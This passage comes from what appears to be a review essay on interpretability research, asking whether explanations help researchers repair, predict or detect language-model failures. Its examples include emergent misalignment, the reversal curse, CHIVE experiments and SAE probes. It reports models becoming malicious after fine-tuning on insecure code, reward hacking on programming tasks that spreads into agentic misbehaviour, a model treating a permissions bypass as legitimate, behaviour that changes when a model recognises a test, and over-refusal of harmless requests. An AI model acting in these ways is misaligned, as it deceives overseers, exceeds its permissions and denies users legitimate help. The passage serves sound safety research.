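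Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on flawed code strengthens the bad characters because they make flawed code more likely. Those characters then influence the model's answers to everything else.

Later work supports the persona account and shows that it is more than a post-hoc explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with single features. They raised misalignment in normal models to as much as 62% and brought it close to its original level in misaligned ones. Researchers who start from a misaligned model could be describing a result of the training instead of the cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem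 by identifying the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed and comparing them with random directions.

Knowing the mechanism still wasn't necessary for the repair, which anyone able to fine-tune the model could have done without an SAE. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. They report using 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples would make 140. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

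The explanation does help make sense of the second result. If the same few characters cause all the misbehaviour, good examples on any subject might weaken them. A developer who had seen only the model's answers would have less reason to expect training on good health advice to repair damage done by training on code. But trying it takes so little data that the developer could have discovered this by accident.

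Developers can also prevent the problem by checking their training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, bad health advice caused misalignment at 25% of the data, while insecure code had to reach 75%. To study the model's original training, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This search could give developers a new way to choose training data, but showing that the features help would require comparing it with simply removing documents that a text classifier rates as villainous.

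### When the data has to stay as it is

In 2024, Samuel Marks and others developed SHIFT, a method for cases where developers have no better examples to train on. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely largely on gender. The researchers examined the SAE features that affected its decisions, switched off those that seemed to concern gender, and retrained the classifier's final step on the same biased biographies. It was then nearly as accurate on balanced biographies as a classifier trained on balanced data.

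SHIFT replaced the missing data with human judgement, since people had to recognise which features concerned gender and decide that gender shouldn't matter. The ordinary alternative, as with the résumés in the hiring study, would be to delete the gendered words. SHIFT therefore has the advantage only when traces of gender are hard to remove from the text.

Helena Casademunt and others applied a similar idea to emergent misalignment in 2025, with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They found directions in the model's activations that represented unwanted concepts, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. The model could no longer reduce its errors by strengthening those concepts, so it had to learn the task in some other way. After training, the model ran with nothing removed. When the model was fine-tuned on the insecure code, the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without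 changing the data, and the model still learned to write that code.

This would suit a security team that wants flawed code for testing its defences but doesn't want a malicious model. Training on secure code would undo the skill the team wants, but training on health advice might not. Wang and colleagues found that the model they repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one they repaired with secure code. Training on health advice may therefore have done much of what the ablation was designed to do.

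The two results don't show which method is better, because the researchers used different models and measures. A tenfold reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate, and Wang and colleagues repaired a model after the damage instead of preventing it. For a fair comparison, researchers would train copies of one model on the same insecure code, using ablation for some copies and a little good health advice for others. They would then measure how much insecure code each copy still wrote and how often it gave malicious answers outside coding.

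Ablation also requires knowing what to remove. Casademunt and her colleagues already knew that training on insecure code could make a model malicious. A developer who didn't know about a side effect in advance would have to recognise the harmful directions before seeing the harm. Persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits, might help.

### Facts learned in one direction

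Suppose the hospital trains its model on the sentence "Dr Okafor is the head of cardiology". The model may learn to complete "Dr Okafor is" but still fail when a patient asks who the head of cardiology is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

Explanations for the reversal curse mostly concern training, not particular attention heads or features. Language models learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Training on the sentence about Dr Okafor makes "cardiology" more likely after the name, but doesn't have to make the name more likely after "cardiology". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that this happens in two very simple models, under certain assumptions, and then tests it in larger ones. The researchers trained the larger models on 200 made-up pairs of facts, 140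 in both directions and 60 in only one. Even after 140 examples of how the relation reverses, the models became no more likely to complete the 60 missing reversals, and sometimes less likely.

This explanation suggests that the training text has to put the second item first, and that more text in the original order won't help. Researchers had already suggested this repair, the most obvious one, before they had the explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) mentions reversed data as a possible remedy but states that nobody had yet investigated the underlying reason. The paper attributes part of the problem to the training objective and calls for mechanistic research into how the model answers.

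*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a method that divides each text into chunks, reverses the order of the chunks and trains the model on both versions. The words within a chunk keep their order, so "head of cardiology" remains readable when it moves to the front. Fine-tuning on made-up facts in this way raised accuracy on reversed questions from 0% to between 70% and 100%. In a model's original training, the method did not harm ordinary prediction, and it improved results on standard tests when the amount of data was the limiting factor. A program can reverse all the text, so developers don't need to know which facts a model will have trouble with.

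A single hospital might only need to include its staff list with each question, since the theoretical study found no reversal curse when the fact was in the model's prompt. This would be impractical for everything a model learns from the internet, so reversed training has the advantage there.

Understanding the failure does help researchers decide what counts as a repair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging two parts of a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, every cardiologist is a doctor, but not every doctor is a cardiologist. A model that learned to reverse everything would score perfectly on the usual tests while making new mistakes, so the tests should also include statements it shouldn't reverse. But researchers can see this from the logic of the statements, without examining any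 activations.

### What automated researchers chose

In the three cases so far, people decided which methods to try. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave that decision to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a study done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could change the training data or the objective, or use a model's activations. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents couldn't train on the tests or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

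Chen and colleagues scored a method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model is honest 60% of the time and training raises this to 90%, the method has closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75% of the gap. They combined three to five tests for each failure so that a method scored zero if its result on any test did not improve. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

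The agents used the models' internals in a minority of their attempts. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 24% included activation steering. For jailbreaks, they combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction that interpretability researchers had described in 2024 and that controls refusal. Chen and colleagues describe the winning methods for only two failures, sycophancy and deception.

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's stated belief instead of telling the truth. The winning method steered one copy of the model away from sycophancy and used it as a teacher. A second copy learned to match the teacher's word probabilities, so the finished model needed no steering. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some components forbidden to find out what each one contributed.

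| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus matching an unsteered teacher | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from learning from a teacher, which requires no interpretability. Chen and colleagues attribute the last 7.7 points mainly to steering, but the difference could be due to chance because they ran each search only once. In a related experiment on the same failure, set-ups differed by as much as 12 points, but repeated runs of one set-up differed by even more. They also didn't test these restricted versions on new benchmarks.

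Even if steering did help, it didn't explain the failure. The agents needed a direction that separated sycophantic from honest answers, but they could use it without knowing how the model came to agree with the user.

The winning method for deception relied on data. The agents put a false statement in a prompt, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and trained the model to correct it. They paired this with an otherwise identical prompt containing the true statement, which the model had to accept, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. In the run that Anthropic reports, the best method closed 82% of the gap. Six human researchers working on the same failure averaged 20%, though they had no chance to test and improve their ideas.

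Interpretability may have helped in a small way. The agents trained only the attention weights, not the MLP blocks, because Geva and others had found in 2021 that the MLP blocks store facts. But Chen and colleagues don't compare this choice with training all the weights, so it may have made no difference.

The best human proposal for fixing deception also cited an experiment in which researchers copied activations from a neutral prompt into one where a user was pressing the model to agree. The model's resistance to the pressure rose from 49% to 86%, which suggests that it still had the right answer available. This supported the proposal's plan to train the model to answer as it would without pressure. But the agents reached the same basic plan by observing that the model answered a neutral question correctly and gave the wrong answer under pressure.

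In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only the training data, without using the model's internals. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full usual training. The 65% figure is probably inflated, because the agent guided its search with the same kind of audit used to score the result. Still, the experiment gives a baseline for judging whether an explanation improves training more than a fast, automatic search through training data does.

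### Whether retraining removes a failure or hides it

A failure that retraining has only suppressed may return in another format, during a longer task or after further training. If this happens often, an explanation could be useful even when it doesn't improve the first test score.

Both repaired GPT-4o models had almost stopped giving malicious answers to the test questions, but the one trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another subject may mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while good examples from the original subject do more to reverse the training that caused it. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had decreased after 180 steps but were still above their original level.

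Chen and colleagues found clearer evidence when they let agents optimise a single benchmark. The best method against prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents had used. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. They repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three different benchmarks. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but each team's best method had almost no average effect on tests the team hadn't used.

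Broader training largely solved this problem without an explanation of the failures. When the agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once, the leading method for every failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked in almost all of the longer simulated conversations, including with models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

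In another 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic trained models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, which led to wider misalignment. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they continued to misbehave when acting as agents. More varied safety training reduced the problem, so the improvement again came from training on a wider range of situations rather than from explaining the mechanism.

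Developers can't always tell which situations they need to cover. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Training may never have removed the behaviour, so the incidents don't show that it had returned. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. It couldn't identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models and thinks changes to training were probably responsible. If so, training reduced the failure without a full explanation of its cause.

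A model can also appear safer because it refuses more requests. When Chen and colleagues tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, the method with the best safety score reached 48.0 on their combined measure, but they rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed all their checks scored 21.6. When they treated each failure separately, the winning method always lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions, in five of the ten cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The checks were too imprecise for drops of that size to count as significant.

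Repairs made inside a model can hide a failure just as easily, as Guo and colleagues found using multiple-choice questions. Steering a model away from a toxic persona may also leave the cause of the persona in place, so the bad behaviour could return when the steering stops.

Explanations may be more useful for checking a repair than for making one. Wang and colleagues found that when only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic-persona feature became more active even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Researchers could measure the same feature in the two repaired GPT-4o models, then train both on a few bad examples and count how many it takes to make each one misaligned again. If the model with the more active feature needs fewer, measuring the feature would have revealed a weakness that the models' nearly identical test scores did not show.

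## Whether explanations predict behaviour on new inputs

An explanation that leads to no better repair may still be correct, and the natural way to check it is to test whether it predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. Anyone who knows why a model makes an error should know which change to the input would remove it. The colleague at the hospital who blamed the emergency being mentioned late could predict that moving it to the first line would help. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a full understanding of a model might let people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but concedes that current methods struggle to detect failures to generalize.

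The colleague made that prediction without looking inside the model, so an internal explanation has to predict better than a careful reader can. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on more than a thousand predictions.

### Finding unexpected behaviour and its cause

CHIVE uses AI agents for most of the work. For the main test, it ran Google's Gemma-3-27B on 4,714 prompts, mostly from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and looked for anything unexpected that happened in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour it found, it wrote one yes-or-no question, which another model used to count the behaviour in every later batch.

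Opus then looked for the cause by editing the prompt. Each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments. For each experiment, Opus made an edit, collected 30 new responses and recorded how often the behaviour occurred. At the end, Opus wrote an explanation, and a separate AI judge scored how well the experiments supported it. An investigation for the main test cost about $1.90.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by *max*, rounds down and adds *min*. With a *max* of 10 and a *min* of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. The table shows how often Gemma made this mistake after various edits.

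| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Parameters renamed *upper* and *lower* | 57% |
| Gemma asked to find bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed *range* and *offset* | 20% |
| Parameters renamed *a* and *b* | 3% |

Opus found, without examining Gemma's internals, that Gemma was misreading the function because the names *max* and *min* suggest the limits of a range. The error became rarer as the names suggested limits less strongly, and the rest of the script clearly had nothing to do with it.

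Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they scored predictions only against the measured outcomes. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because Opus had selected those edits for testing. The team dropped claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or results it couldn't reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

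### What the tools added

A predictor agent then read each conversation and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also query one of three tools up to five times per claim. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), writes a description of the activations at a chosen token. The third, an SAE, listed the fifteen most active features at each chosen token with their labels. In earlier tests, all three had helped investigators find behaviours planted by fine-tuning.

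The table gives the AUROC of three different predictors.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. To find a set-up in which the tools helped, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of queries and tokens, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 optimize them overnight. With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, changing the number of queries and tokens gave differences between −0.012 and +0.004, none distinguishable from zero. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, even when it wrote out its reasoning first.

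Nobody knows how much room for improvement a transcript-only score of 0.81 leaves, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

### Why the tools missed the causal link

In the randomNum case, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor guess that the names were the cause, but the description doesn't identify them as such. Gemma might also have inferred this from the formula or the rest of the script, and the predictor had to work out which.

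The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA's output on 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three. Looser hints of a connection appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones, and they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by 0.001.

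One reason may be that the tools describe a single run of the model, in which the parameters were called *max* and *min* and Gemma got the range wrong. A claim about the cause also concerns a run with different names, and a list of what was active in the first run may contain no information about the second. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools could extract the causal information from the activations or whether the activations lack it, in which case researchers would have to study weights or circuits.

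The NLA's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" on the streaming site Twitch, although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. Without the NLA, the predictor noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt, and gave a 56% probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor concluded that changing the default would make little difference, and lowered its probability to 32%. Changing the default in fact eliminated the behaviour.

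The NLA made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The tools' earlier successes involved a different kind of behaviour, such as keeping a secret word. If researchers fine-tune a model to do this, the word may show up in its activations without being in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. The cause of an ordinary error is usually in the prompt, where any reader can see it. A commenter under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, suggested another difference, that some errors may come straight from correlations in the training data, which would leave little processing for a tool to detect.

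Supporters of these tools often say that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to find the cause of an odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but these explanations could have been suggested without looking inside the model.

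### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about the testing of new models. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues describe two ways that work differs from their test. First, most of the behaviours CHIVE found were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, whereas Anthropic might examine a model that writes code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations inside the model. Second, anyone who can run the model can see the outcome of a CHIVE edit directly, while Anthropic uses the tools in system cards mainly for questions that nobody can settle by running the model.

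System cards also tend to describe what a model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a statement often implies a prediction. The example above is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it thought the bypass illegitimate. They would treat such causal claims as only suggestive until the tools do better on cases that people can check. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

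Samuel Marks, a co-author, commented on the forum version that the test was fair and had lowered his opinion of the tools, but that he had expected them to help most in other cases. He gave the example of a model that refrains from seriously harming someone because it recognises a test. The obvious check is to make the test more realistic, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. Marks is right that methods that don't look inside the model are weak in such cases. But a wrong reading of the activations would also be hardest to notice in them, so the tools' record on easier cases matters more.

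### Training models to predict themselves

The same experiments were useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. After each response, they asked the model whether a certain edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer measured in the experiments. They did the same with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which also ran its own investigations.

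Both models became much better at predicting their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt that they hadn't trained on. In one test, users described a personal dispute and added their own opinion about who was at fault. The model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The figures for Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training, were 67% and 12%. On new CHIVE investigations, the trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC.

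This improvement doesn't seem to come from a model's access to its own internals. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on the data about Llama, also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Both models learned from a record of thousands of edits and their results, which anyone can collect from outside. Training them to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong ones.

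An internal explanation therefore has to predict better than a second method that works from outside the model. The hospital's colleague could edit a few hundred messages, record which edits changed the model's verdict, and train a small model to predict which new edits would change it.

### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

The results are better when researchers start from a mechanism they have already verified. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks. In one, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two others.

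Earlier research had suggested that models do this by checking the price against the lower limit and against the upper limit, then combining the results. Huang and colleagues searched for the directions in the activations that hold the result of each check. They swapped candidate directions between pairs of prompts and kept those that changed the answer as this account predicts.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, applies the same kind of swap to a new prompt. The researchers run the model on the new prompt and save the activations along the chosen directions. They then insert these into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly. The new prompt's score is the fraction of swaps that give the output the account implies, so 9 out of 10 scores 0.9. A high score suggests the model solved the new prompt in its usual way, and so probably got it right.

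Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing dollar signs with pound signs. The table shows one such change for each task. The scores are AUROC, and the confidence column gives the best of four versions.

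| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name isn't repeated? | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is the city in? | Different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
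| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded instructions | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, including these five, and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe scored higher on prices in the original format, at 0.955 against 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had presumably learned something about the dollar prompts that had little to do with comparing prices.

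The advantage depended on how much the researchers knew about the task. On ordinary MMLU questions, which range from algebra to international law, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions share little except their multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of what the model does.

These are predictions in a limited sense, because the method estimates whether an answer is right only after the model has processed the prompt and produced that answer. It doesn't identify in advance which kinds of message the hospital should worry about. Huang and colleagues also compared the method only with other signals from the model itself. They didn't compare it with outside checks, such as a line of code that tests whether £5 lies between £3 and £7, or a stronger model that reads the question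 and judges the answer. Their study is good evidence that causal variables are more reliable than other internal signals, but it leaves open whether they are more reliable than outside checks.

### Internal patterns that predict without causing

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can predict its behaviour reliably. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a partial exception. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. A network could check whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or whether the brackets were properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Their answers differed only on strings such as ")(", which has one of each bracket but isn't properly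 nested.

The networks' answers on familiar strings were indistinguishable, but some networks had attention heads that treated a position differently if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. Networks with this pattern on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. Predictions based on both the pattern and the researchers' settings for the network and its training were more accurate than predictions based on the settings alone.

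Yet when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. Like Woodward's barometer, the pattern was a sign of the rule but not the mechanism behind it. Li and colleagues could confirm that the sign was reliable because they had hundreds of networks to compare. Causes can still matter to a hospital with only one model, because knowing that the model uses a feature may be the best reason to expect the feature to remain informative when the inputs change.

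### Forecasting the effects of training

Other predictions are about what training will do to a model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of a character trait, such as sycophancy. Like the simplest steering directions, a persona vector is a difference between average activations, in this case between responses that show the trait and responses that don't.

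Chen and her co-authors found that these vectors could be used to forecast the effect of fine-tuning. Developers run the model on the proposed training examples and measure how far the activations lie along the vector. Examples whose activations lie further towards sycophancy should make the model more sycophantic. A developer could therefore reject a dataset before paying to train on it. The forecast should be more accurate than the ratings of a language model that reads the same examples and judges how sycophantic they are; otherwise it isn't worth using.

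A forecast based only on the training data can't account for differences in training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, it found that LoRA training on insecure code strengthened a misaligned persona in a model with 32 billion weights, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Any score based on the data and the original model would be the same for both runs, so it would be wrong about one of them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* proposes including the training method in the forecast. The risk should be greatest when the method can change the model only in limited ways and the harmful data look least like open misbehaviour.

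Predictions of an intervention's effect based on the direction can also be wrong. In a model with 7 billion weights, steering away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, when it should have reduced it. A random change of the same size did reduce misalignment. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

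Developers can make forecasts from a model's behaviour alone, without a persona vector, but only after training the model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on familiar subjects and on new ones. The two rates often lay on a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts 16%, 50% and 84% to roughly −1, 0 and 1. As a hypothetical example, suppose the transformed value for new subjects is half the value for familiar ones, minus 1. A model that shows the persona 50% of the time on familiar subjects would then show it about 16% of the time on new ones, and a model at 84% would drop to about 31%. The measured line was steeper when researchers trained only early layers than when they trained only later ones.

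Researchers might also be able to forecast the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that uses only runs without steering. It combines a probe for each behaviour with an estimate of how a change at one layer will affect a later one. As with persona vectors, the question is narrow, and researchers can check the answer by carrying out the intervention.

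### Why the results differ

The studies with positive results all tested for something specific. Huang and colleagues knew what the model had to compute and where it stored the result, and Li and colleagues knew the two rules that a network could have learned. Persona vectors measure one trait the developer has named in advance. In CHIVE, by contrast, the error could be almost anything, and the predictor had to search for its cause in descriptions of whatever was active in the model.

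The studies also differed in what the predictors could do. Huang and colleagues' best method was to insert activations from one run into others and observe what changed. Karvonen and colleagues let predictors read but not edit, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would discover the answer, and one that could edit the activations would come close to discovering it. Their result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching or steering.

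The baselines explain much of the remaining difference. CHIVE's tools had to improve on a strong language model that had read the whole conversation, while Huang and colleagues' method had to beat the model's own confidence and ordinary probes. Verified causal variables could easily beat confidence and probes without improving on the language model. Only the bracket study ruled out predicting the model's behaviour from its answers on familiar inputs, because it made those answers nearly identical.

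A fairer test of mechanistic explanations would let researchers experiment on some cases and then predict the model's behaviour on others. They could patch activations in twenty scripts where parameter names mislead Gemma, write down what they think the mechanism is, and predict which of a hundred new scripts will mislead it. A second team would make the same predictions after editing the prompts in the original twenty scripts as often as it liked, but without looking inside the model. If the first team predicted better, its explanation would contain information that even thorough testing from the outside had missed.

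## Whether explanations help to detect failures they cannot fix

Predicting which edit will remove an error requires a fairly good idea of its cause, but a detector can work with a rougher idea because it only has to give a warning.

Detection can work where repair has failed. In the triage study, a probe identified hazards well, but steering left most of the misses uncorrected. In AxBench, probe directions were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. A probe can detect a pattern that later layers ignore, whereas an intervention has to change something those layers use. A repair also has to supply the right answer. Suppose a model's activations differ consistently when it guesses the dose of a drug. A probe could learn to flag the guesses, but changing those activations would not supply the correct dose.

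### What a warning is worth

The hospital could respond to a warning by refusing to let the model sort the message, by sending the message to a nurse, or by saving it for developers to study. These responses differ in cost, so they need different degrees of accuracy. If acting on a flag costs *C*, and prevents a loss of *L* whenever the flag is correct, then acting pays on average when the share of correct flags, *P*, is large enough that

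*P* × *L* > *C*, or *P* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a missed emergency does as much harm as 200 unnecessary readings by a nurse. Sending flagged messages to a nurse is then worthwhile if more than one flag in 200 is correct. Refusing a message might do the same harm as 20 readings, because the patient has to phone the hospital instead, so refusal would be worthwhile only if more than one flag in ten is correct. If 3% of a detector's flags are correct, it is worth sending the flagged messages to a nurse but not refusing them.

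Saving flagged messages for study takes the fewest resources, and it can also help to fix the model. Once a nurse has labelled the messages, the colleague has more examples of the failure for fine-tuning.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one place in the model, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Researchers at Google DeepMind expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to find only the main concepts, and so to keep working when the inputs changed. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that they had tested this idea by training probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B.

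They trained the probes on 4,046 requests. For the out-of-distribution test, they took 3,850 requests from other datasets and altered some of them in ways that did not appear in the training data. Some alterations disguised a harmful request, while others made a harmful request harmless by changing the task, for instance by asking only for synonyms of its key words.

The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution requests. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about twenty features, SAE probes did well on new requests of the same kind but clearly worse than the ordinary probe out of distribution, where the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

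Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. In training, it scored about 0.001 lower than a probe on the original activations, and out of distribution it scored 0.048 lower. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered most when the inputs changed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that SAEs can miss most features. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

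The ordinary probe's score may be near-perfect only because the requests were easy to tell apart. Smith and colleagues don't report how well a classifier would do from the text alone, which would help to test this.

SAEs might also have done badly on a single task by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It simulated a practitioner who picks the method that scores best on validation examples and applies it to new ones. If SAE probes have an advantage that shows up in validation, adding them to the ordinary methods should raise the score on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average score slightly. They also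 didn't help on average when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

On eight tasks with altered inputs, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In one of them, a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms picked out English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded mostly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

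Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Its SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of this kind of advantage came from a weak baseline. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the ordinary probes weight tokens across the whole text too.

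### Probes in deployed systems

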